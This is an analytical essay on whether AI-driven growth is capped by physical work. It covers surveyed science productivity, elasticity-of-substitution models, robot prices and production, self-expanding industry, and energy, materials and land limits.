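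The pattern supports the premise that AI expands intelligence work much faster than physical work. But physical work can't be the only obstacle. The surveyed researchers considered generating ideas the most important activity for new discoveries, and thinking of a hypothesis requires no equipment, yet generating ideas makes up only 4.2 percent of Claude sessions and 2.1 percent of Claude Code sessions. Perhaps scientists don't trust AI's ideas yet, or they enjoy coming up with their own.

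*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) uses OpenAI data to study 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's use, but scientists exploring new directions often ask the AI to propose what to investigate. They also go back to check, clarify or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and a faster model doesn't necessarily save that time.

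### The projected gains for different fields

The Anthropic report also contains scenarios for how much AI could raise scientific output with the same research budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) gives the main results:

| Scenario | Computer science | Statistics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI, widely adopted | 1.96 times | 2.02 times | 1.41 times |
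| AI does all non-physical work | 15 to 16 times | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

Biology and materials science are in the same range as chemistry. Researchers in these fields spend roughly 40 percent of their time on physical work, which the scenario leaves to people. These are calculations about possible futures, and nobody has observed a sixteenfold increase in the output of any field.

The first row is easy to check with arithmetic. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, current AI could take over 27 to 52 percent of the researcher hours in a new project. If scientists spread the freed hours evenly over the remaining work, output rises by a factor of between 1/(1 − 0.27) = 1.37 and 1/(1 − 0.52) = 2.08. The published figures for the three fields fall in this range.

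The second row depends on a model. In Benjamin Jones's 2025 framework, a laboratory has a fixed budget and gives each task to whichever of people or machines does it more cheaply. If AI takes over a fraction γ (gamma) of the tasks and does C times as much per dollar as a researcher, output rises by a factor of

[γ × C^(σ − 1) + (1 − γ)]^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. As AI becomes almost free, this approaches (1/(1 − γ))^(1/(1 − σ)), the same limit as for an economy whose workers can change sectors. The reason is the same too: the laboratory stops spending money on data analysis and spends it on experiments.

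If the scenarios use this framework, we can calculate σ from the published gains. In a field with 40 percent physical work, a three- to fourfold gain implies a σ of about 0.2 to 0.3 if AI is almost free. But a field without physical work gains exactly C, so the 15- to 16-fold gains in several computational fields may mean that AI in the scenario is only about 16 times as cost-effective as a researcher. In that case, σ would be between about 0.4 and 0.7. All of these values are below 1 because the 2025 framework assumes complements. The large difference between fields therefore follows partly from that assumption and can't count as evidence for it.

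Laboratory fields would lag behind computational ones even without a ceiling. The next table shows the formula's results for a laboratory field with 40 percent physical work and a computational field with 5 percent.

| Output per dollar of AI compared with a researcher | Laboratory field, σ = 0.5 | Laboratory field, σ = 1 | Computational field, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 3.3 times | 5.3 times | 12 times |
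| 1,000 times | 5.7 times | 63 times | 156 times |
| Unlimited | 6.25 times | no limit | 400 times |

If chemistry speeds up less than statistics over the next few years, that will fit both middle columns. Their predictions differ only when AI becomes much cheaper still, at which point chemistry gains little more if σ = 0.5 but continues to accelerate if σ = 1. A good test of saturation would therefore follow one laboratory field over time instead of comparing it with statistics once.

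The scenarios do not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, which would lower the gains in laboratory fields. Unless better planning saved materials, a chemistry group that spends 30 percent of its budget on them could run at most 3.3 times as many experiments with the same money, even if everything else were free.

The comparison of research tasks also excludes the 63.4 percent of researchers' working time that the dataset behind the report puts into teaching, reviewing and other activities that aren't research. This omission may be just as important, but in the other direction. If AI saved a quarter of those hours, researchers would have 43 percent more time for research, and they could spend all of it in the laboratory.

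### Untested hypotheses

Work usually piles up in front of a bottleneck. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. They also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that, as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation. The survey is the most direct evidence so far for the mechanism that Kording and Marinescu describe, because it comes from people who have plenty of AI and can report what they lack.

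A queue of untested hypotheses doesn't show how long the shortage of laboratory capacity will last. If laboratories just haven't had time to expand, the queue will shrink once they hire technicians and buy equipment. The number of hypotheses may not mean much either, since AI has made them very easy to produce and little is lost if mediocre ones go untested.

AI can also get more out of the same number of experiments by choosing better ones. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 compounds a year and 5 of them work. If AI's suggestions raise that to 20, the laboratory makes four times as many discoveries without additional bench work. The most it can achieve this way is 100, a twentyfold gain. The gain saturates there, as it does with the shovel that wastes no movement, but a laboratory that starts at 5 percent is far from that limit.

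In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes further bottlenecks in biomedicine that are mostly outside the laboratory. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Physical work is slow partly because cells take time to grow, but funding agencies face no such physical limit. If much of the delay is institutional, data on slow laboratory fields will make the physical bottleneck look more severe than it is.

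Output is also hard to measure. Researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but on fewer topics, according to Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026). Productive researchers may be quicker to adopt AI, which would explain part of the difference. And if AI makes papers easier to write without making discoveries easier, counting papers overstates the gain. The higher paper count and narrower range of topics are weak evidence about whether returns to intelligence are high or low.

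### A trial in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people with physical work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or one that could use only the internet, and asked both to carry out a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the set, a difference that was not statistically significant.

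A saturation theorist would expect this result, because instructions are of limited use to someone who has never held a pipette, and the internet already supplied plenty of them. But only about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant either.

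The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones might diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph or talk a beginner through each movement. Measuring the returns to more intelligence would require repeating the trial with several models of increasing ability. If the novices' success rate rose with the first few models and then leveled off well below that of trained technicians, the likely reason would be the novices' limited manual skill.

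### Rapid progress in AI and ordinary growth in productivity

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks, which is a tenfold increase in a year. Meanwhile, output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was near the bottom of its range for the past two years.

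The contrast may be the beginning of saturation, but the productivity figure would look much the same if AI were simply new. Korinek and colleagues estimate that firms used AI for about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. Even if AI cut the cost of that work by 55 percent, as in their most extreme scenario for 2030, the direct saving would be less than 0.8 percent of total costs. A saving that small could not produce a boom at any elasticity of substitution, so the elasticity hardly affects the productivity figure yet.

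The two measurements also have different units. A model that can do ten-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks isn't necessarily ten times as useful. It might be barely more useful to a company that needs thousands of short emails, or far more useful to one that previously needed a person to supervise every step. METR's measure covers mostly software work, while output per hour includes work in nursing homes, restaurants and building sites.

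Some of the early effort to adopt AI may lower measured productivity. When employees spend a month reorganizing their work around AI, statisticians count the hours but not the better organization that results. The benefit appears only later, as higher output per hour.

Delay and saturation should affect productivity differently as firms use AI for more of their work. If delay explains today's figures, productivity growth should pick up as AI's share of work rises from 1.4 percent to 10 or 20 percent. Saturation should appear first in firms that already use AI for nearly everything they can. Their output per worker would stop rising as models improved, but would still rise if they added machines or staff in physical jobs.

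### Jobs and pay

According to Kording and Marinescu's employment indicator, automation can't be lowering wages unless the intelligence sector's share of jobs is falling. The figures for 2026 don't show a large fall in that share, but they give some reason to watch it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Total headcount there shows no discernible fall.

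A gap of 19 percent is serious for the workers affected, but it would barely change the indicator. If young workers in the most exposed jobs made up 2 percent of all employment, losing 19 percent of them would lower the intelligence sector's share by about 0.4 percentage points, even if all of them went into physical work. Exposed jobs are also not quite the same as intelligence jobs, since a receptionist, for example, may do many tasks that AI can do but has to be at the front desk.

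The division of income has shifted more visibly. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 may become the first year below half since records began in 1929, the International Business Times reported in December. A falling share is consistent with automation but does not mean that automation is lowering wages. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, workers' share of output falls from 87 to 29 percent as AI takes over the first 30 percent of intelligence tasks, while wages rise by a third.

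Pay in the physical trades would be more informative, because both of the model's forces affect it. If AI is making physical work more valuable, the pay of mechanics, nurses and hairdressers should be rising faster than prices. If displaced office workers are crowding into these jobs, pay should stagnate while the number of workers grows. Electricians' pay, the usual example, is a poor guide at the moment because technology companies need electricians to build data centers. It could rise for as long as the construction boom lasts, even if AI made no other physical work more valuable.

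## Whether the non-automatable sector can be expanded or automated

The data centers that keep electricians busy are part of the physical sector, and firms build them because AI has made them profitable. The ceiling on output depends on the amount of physical production, so AI raises the ceiling if it increases that production. A commenter on Körding and Marinescu's op-ed took this objection furthest, arguing that intelligence could design robots, and factories to make them, that quickly gain almost unlimited influence on the physical world. The commenter could not see why the model leaves this out.

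AI could enlarge the physical sector by attracting investment, improving machines and methods, running robots, helping firms redesign their products, and steering research toward whatever holds output back. Some of these would raise the ceiling on output once, others would make it rise faster, and robots might remove it.

### More machines and buildings

When AI makes intelligence plentiful, machines and buildings become relatively scarce and earn more. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, an extra unit of physical capital adds 0.05 to output before any automation and 0.95 once AI does all the intelligence work. After AI capital has doubled another ten times, an extra unit adds 6.3. That return is more than a hundred times the original, which would give investors a strong reason to build more physical capital.

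How fast the ceiling then rises depends on how fast firms can build. In the baseline, once everyone works in the physical sector, doubling the stock of machines and buildings raises physical production, and therefore the ceiling, by 51 percent. US capital input has grown by 3.4 percent a year. At that rate, it doubles in about 21 years and the ceiling rises by about 2 percent a year.

That pace comes from decades in which investors had no special reason to hurry. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) collected cases where there was reason to hurry. Tesla took eight months from breaking ground in Shanghai to producing trial cars. During the Second World War, US fighter plane production went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling each year. Building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, despite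 wartime urgency and plenty of government money.

Investment alone can't remove the ceiling, because machines need people to operate them. In the baseline, even an unlimited stock of machines raises the ceiling only from 13.9 to 68. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the US economy today consumes about four fifths of what it produces because more factories would have no workers to staff them.

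### Better machines, materials and methods

Inventions let a plumber or an excavator do more in a day. If AI-assisted research doubled what every machine and worker in the physical sector could produce, the ceiling on output would double too. Doubling would take about 70 years at 1 percent improvement a year, and about 14 years at 5 percent.

The room for improvement depends on what researchers are trying to improve. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* compares the energy that factories use to make materials with the minimum that thermodynamics allows. The best iron and aluminum plants use about twice the minimum, so no invention could cut their energy use by more than about half. Decades of engineering have barely narrowed this gap.

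Redesigning products offers more scope. A silicon solar panel takes about a year to produce the energy that went into making it, largely because most of its mass protects it against decades of weather. Binder estimates that a solar power system designed to last only one year could recover the energy used to make it, including its storage and 1,000 kilometers of power lines, in about ten days. The design relies on light-absorbing materials that nobody yet produces at scale.

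Research on physical things is itself partly physical, which limits how much AI can speed it up. In Anthropic's scenarios for science, AI that does all non-physical work raises the output of chemistry three- to fourfold. If physical productivity now grows by 1 percent a year, and three to four times as much research would make it grow three to four times as fast, the ceiling would double in about 20 years instead of 70. That would be a historic improvement but far short of a singularity. It is also generous to assume that growth rises in proportion to research, because ideas tend to get harder to find.

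### Robots

Kording and Marinescu expect robots to improve much more slowly than AI. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, measured in 2015 dollars, and the decline is slowing. On average, the price halved about every 13 years, while the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. They allow that progress in robotics could make physical labor far easier to replace.

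Hardware prices are a poor guide to the cost of automating a job if most of the expense is in programming the robot. Suppose, for illustration, that a robotic arm costs $20,000 and engineers charge $60,000 to program it for one job. Halving the price of the arm would save an eighth of the total, while AI that could learn the job by itself would save up to three quarters. The reader who told Kording that robots lack intelligence more than hardware was making a similar point.

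Binder supports them with history. Industrial arms have exceeded human precision and strength for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so people had to program every movement. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. The machines were evidently good enough for skilled work when a person controlled them.

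Bayesian Investor is just as optimistic but holds nearly the opposite view of the obstacle. Bayesian Investor thinks robot software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more computing power and data, so ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint. Because these two optimists disagree about what is holding robots back, their optimism is weaker evidence than it would be if they agreed, though neither thinks a fundamental discovery is missing.

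#### Prices and production in 2026

Some robots have become cheap. According to Binder, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells its child-sized humanoid, the G1, for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. Denain and Rivière report that entry-level four-legged robots cost about $1,600, after Chinese manufacturers undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent. But Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the G1's price is probably a poor guide to the price of a machine that could do an adult's work.

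Whether robot production looks fast or slow depends on the type of robot. Denain and Rivière give these estimates:

| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

Most of the industrial robots in Kording and Marinescu's price data are of the slowest-growing kind. Humanoid robots are the fastest-growing kind, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

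Estimates of how many humanoid robots manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts of 19,100 and just over 22,000 from two research firms, and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of more than 30,000 for Chinese manufacturers alone. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, an increase of 432 percent. The head of another Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 for China, as 廖 (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. Even the lowest figure exceeds the estimate for all of 2025.

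The number of robots is more impressive than their abilities. At a Beijing trade show in August, humanoids sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt, and manufacturers have put some on trial factory lines. Other systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Denain and Rivière wrote in April that most humanoids can't do much useful work. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) instead measures which work robots could do if they learned to generalize across tasks, objects and environments, and treats the result as an upper bound.

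The price of robots would matter little if they worked well. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock. A robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed for 40 hours a week would take almost two years. Both could be good investments, but only the first would make companies rush to buy robots.

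#### What robots do to the ceiling

A robot that can do a physical worker's job adds to the labor in the physical sector's production function. If firms can build both robots and ordinary machines without limit, physical production grows without limit, and so does the ceiling. The ceiling stays fixed only if people must still do some essential work. Kording and Marinescu defend the model on this basis by renaming its sectors.

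In a numerical example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, computing power becomes sufficient to automate a cognitive task after about 12 years and a physical task after about 92, because the physical task needs ten million times as much. But the example assumes that computing power grows by only about 22 percent a year. If effective computing power doubled every six months, the physical task would take about 13 years, so the delay could be short even if Moravec's paradox holds.

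Manufacturers would also need time to build the robots. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to surge. They think manufacturers could clearly produce 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The scarcest component is the precision reducer, a set of gears that gives a small motor enough force to move a limb. Current production of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

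Even if manufacturers built ten million robots a year, and each worked around the clock and replaced four people, a year's production would do the work of only 40 million people, or roughly 1 percent of the world's workforce. At that rate, people would still do most physical work for some years after capable robots arrived.

### Products that need less physical work

Firms can also redesign their products to need less human work. Suppose a washing machine company's technicians can do 1,000 repairs a week at an hour each. If the company redesigns its machines so that software finds the fault and a technician swaps a module in ten minutes, the limit rises to 6,000. If customers can swap the module themselves, technicians' time no longer limits repairs, although somebody still has to make and deliver the modules.

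Ten-minute repairs raise the ceiling but still require technicians. If customers do the repair themselves, software and a spare part replace the technician, which raises the elasticity of substitution (σ). Even a modest rise in σ has a large effect. In the example with equal weights, going from 0.6 to 0.75 lifts the ceiling from 2.8 to 8 times the initial output. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may keep turning physical tasks into virtual ones and so raise σ over time, and they name this as one of the beliefs that would justify optimism about AI's long-run effect on output.

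The Industrial Revolution is an encouraging precedent. *Explosive Growth from Substitution* describes how cities and early industry grew between 1600 and 1800, but a shortage of land limited their growth because land supplied most of the fuel as well as the food. Steam power then let the economy replace much of that land with coal, and growth accelerated.

Coal, however, replaced one physical input with another, and the change took mines, engines and decades of construction as well as clever engineers. The episode shows that an economy can escape its tightest bottleneck, but not that it can replace physical inputs with thought. Similar redesigns would raise the ceiling on output by easing the shortage of a particular resource, but would leave σ, the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical work, largely unchanged.

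### Research aimed at the bottleneck

Coey criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model for assuming a single stock of ideas, where each new idea raises the productivity of machines by the same percentage at every task. But firms have strong incentives to look for ideas that improve the tasks that limit their output.

Those incentives could become strong. In the example with equal weights and σ = 0.6, the physical sector earns 99 percent of income once intelligence output has grown a thousandfold. Research with a given chance of improving excavators by 1 percent would then pay about a hundred times as much as research with the same chance of improving software by 1 percent.

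This makes the ceiling rise faster, provided that the physical sector responds to research, which it hasn't always done. Baumol's cost disease has given inventors a reason to work on services for decades, yet a haircut still takes about as long as it did. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates also already include the effects of any directed research that firms did in the past. Coey's omission matters most if AI makes research easier to steer, or if the rewards become much larger than they have ever been.

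Coey suggests several other changes to the model. It could treat ideas about AI separately, so that AI could improve itself, and include digital workers whose number grows with investment. AI might also change how well research effort turns into ideas, which the model holds constant. Digital workers would remove the shortage of people only in tasks they can do, so without robots they would mostly add to a sector that is already abundant. Coey concedes that these changes are much easier to suggest than to build, and nobody can yet tell how much they would change the forecasts.

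### Factories that build factories

The five routes have the most effect when combined. If robots can build robots, along with the factories, mines and power plants they need, the physical sector can grow without more workers. Suppose $100 of machinery, including robots, produces $70 of new machinery a year, after subtracting the value of the materials and energy used, and $10 of the old machinery wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows by 60 percent a year and doubles in about a year and a half.

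The formula for the ceiling would still hold at every moment in such an economy. Extra intelligence would add little to what the existing machinery could produce, but the ceiling would double whenever the amount of machinery doubled. The ceiling's doubling time would matter much more than its height.

Robots expand their own numbers only if they build replacements faster than they wear out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) expresses this as a single number:

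(robots built per robot each year / share of robots retired each year) × e^(ka)

Here a is the number of robots, and k measures whether a larger stock makes it easier or harder to build more. The stock grows when the number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

Suppose robots build only 0.8 replacements for each one retired, but each million robots makes production about 10 percent more efficient (k = 0.1 per million). Once people have built about 2.2 million robots, the stock can expand on its own. Now suppose robots start by building 1.5 replacements for each one retired, but each additional million makes production harder because materials become scarce (k = −0.1 per million). The stock then stops growing at about 4 million. A self-expanding industry can therefore also saturate if it depends on something it uses up.

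#### How fast it could double

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder calculates the maximum speed in four steps, using government records of what each US industry buys from the others.

1. For each of 398 sectors, it records the materials, energy and equipment needed per dollar of output, and how fast the equipment wears out.
2. It replaces human labor with robots and computing power, at a cost of $30,000 per robot.
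3. It assumes that the economy reinvests its entire output.
4. It finds the fastest rate at which all sectors can grow together without any of them running short of inputs.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to solve such a problem. The result for US production methods of 2017 depends on how intensively factories run, on construction delays and on how much people consume. The last column is calculated by simple compounding, assuming no other constraints.

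| Assumptions | Doubling time | Physical output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Factories run at the rate for a national emergency | 11 months | 2,600 times |
| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining and energy | 1.2 years | 365 times |
| The same, and people consume part of the output | 2.2 years | 25 times |
| The same, but factories never stop | 1.2 years | 300 times |

According to Binder, Davidson and Hadshar arrived at a similar doubling time in their 2025 work on the industrial explosion for the research organization Forethought. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, adds that outside investors could finance robots faster than robots pay for themselves, so the robot population might double within months. It cites duckweed, a floating plant that doubles in less than two days, as evidence that physics allows much faster replication.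 *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives such comparisons less weight because algae, which reproduce within hours, can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* points out that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines and metals to start growing at these rates immediately. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double even if fully capable AI arrived today. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

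All these figures measure physical output, and GDP could grow much more slowly if machine-made goods became so cheap that people spent little of their income on them. A commenter on Part 1 asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Others replied that rival countries might use the machines for an arms race, though that would not raise living standards.

### Energy, materials and land

Energy would probably be the first constraint. With current technology, a solar power industry needs about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself and everything that goes into it, far longer than the steel or machine tool industries need. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that an economy running on fossil fuels could double in about seven months at most, and one running on solar power in about 17 months.

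Oil would run out quickly. Building a second copy of the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, so it would need another energy source. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

Most metals are less of a problem. Iron is plentiful at any size of economy that *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* considers. Copper ore gets steadily poorer, and an economy ten times today's size would need more than three times as much mining equipment per ton. Aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses, since an aluminum cable is thicker than a copper cable carrying the same current but weighs only half as much.

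Computer chip production may be harder to expand. Commenters on Part 1 doubted that manufacturers could double production of the most advanced chips every year, because the factories are extremely complex and take a long time to equip. Binder answered that chips make up a small part of the capital such an economy needs, but this is a weak reply to a theory of bottlenecks, in which a small essential input can hold back everything else. He conceded that a shortage might not show up in the sector data.

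Land sets a limit that factories cannot expand. In Part 4's estimate, solar panels covering all the world's land would supply about 330 times as much power as the world uses now. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the limit for solar power on Earth at around 3,000 times the current economy's energy capture. This ninefold difference matters little here because an industry that doubled every year would reach the first limit after about eight years and the second after about twelve. Both limits are so far above today's economy that they give little reason to expect AI's effects to be modest.

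### Permits, time and the remaining human tasks

Laws and building times could slow the expansion long before land does. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with an unlimited budget, a new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. In an economy that doubles every year, a factory that takes two years to build would have to be started long before it is needed.

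Binder argues that regulation can delay an industrial explosion but probably not prevent one, because a state that bans robots would only send the factories and the profits to its neighbor. This is plausible for goods that firms can ship, but less so for services that people need where they live, because robots across the border can't staff hospitals in a state that requires human nurses.

Some tasks may also resist automation for technical reasons. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. Binder expects AI to be able to do the last task by then. But an economy that doubles every year grows twentyfold in a little over four years, which leaves little time to automate a task no one had yet managed to automate, or to retrain most of the workforce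 to do it.

### Whether constraints can keep falling

Sceptics reply to all five routes that removing one constraint exposes the next. Binder's own figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* support this. If energy were free, the paper's fossil-fueled economy could double in about five and a half months instead of seven, and machine tools and steel would then limit its growth. Removing the tightest constraint entirely would therefore raise the growth rate by only about 30 percent.

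Yet an economy that doubles every five and a half months is not saturating. Machine tools and steel limit how fast it grows, but it can make more of both. A newly exposed bottleneck restores a fixed ceiling only if nobody can expand it or find a substitute for it. For the sceptics to be right, growth must eventually reach such a bottleneck, and early enough to matter. Land is fixed but would limit growth too late, while human labor that the law or customers insist on could limit it much sooner.

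Output can grow without limit in an economy that always has constraints, as optimists argue, but only if the constraints keep falling and the gains from successive breakthroughs don't shrink too quickly. If every breakthrough raises the ceiling on output by 50 percent, ten of them raise it 58-fold, and it keeps rising without limit. If the first breakthrough raises it by 100 percent, the second by 50, the third by 25 and so on, the ceiling never reaches five times its original height.

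In theory, bottlenecks may or may not prevent explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* models an economy that accumulates both data and capital. Data has diminishing returns and capital wears out, and neither would sustain growth alone, but together they make output infinite in a finite time. These results refute the claim that bottlenecks rule out explosive growth, but they don't show that the real economy meets the conditions for it.

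The same caution applies to Binder's calculation. A forum member who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. Similarly, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* describes the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen, and acknowledges that this prediction may be right.

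### Thirty percent growth by 2040

Bayesian Investor expects economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case. An economy doubles in 2.6 years at 30 percent growth and in 5.7 years at 13 percent.

The disagreement is mostly about when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030 and thinks that Jones and Tonetti's slower calibration implies the 2040s or later. Jones's examples of tasks that will resist automation for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 machines will outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that the others, perhaps dementia care, won't hold growth back.

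The main evidence for that date is AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, which Bayesian Investor claims will carry over to physical ones. It may, but in 2026 humanoid robots are still sorting smartphones at trade shows. Bayesian Investor goes too far in also arguing that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. If energy becomes the weak link, growth still depends on how easily other inputs can replace energy. Unlike human workers, though, power plants can be built by robots.

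Suppose self-expanding industry doubles every 1.2 years while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Under the growth-rate rule, that industry must earn about 18 percent of all income for the economy to grow by 13 percent a year, and about 42 percent for it to grow by 30 percent. If the industry doubles only every 2.2 years, the required shares are 34 and 81 percent. Manufacturing now produces about a tenth of US GDP, so even the 13 percent growth in Jones's fastest case would require an enormous shift toward making machines. Growth of 30 percent would require an economy devoted largely to expanding itself.

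Limits on robot production don't rule this out, but a five-year delay in developing capable robots could. Suppose capable robots arrive in 2030 and production takes three years to reach the 5 to 10 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. If production then doubled every year, manufacturers would make 640 million to 1.3 billion robots a year by 2040. If capable robots arrived in 2035 instead, the figure for 2040 would be 20 to 40 million.
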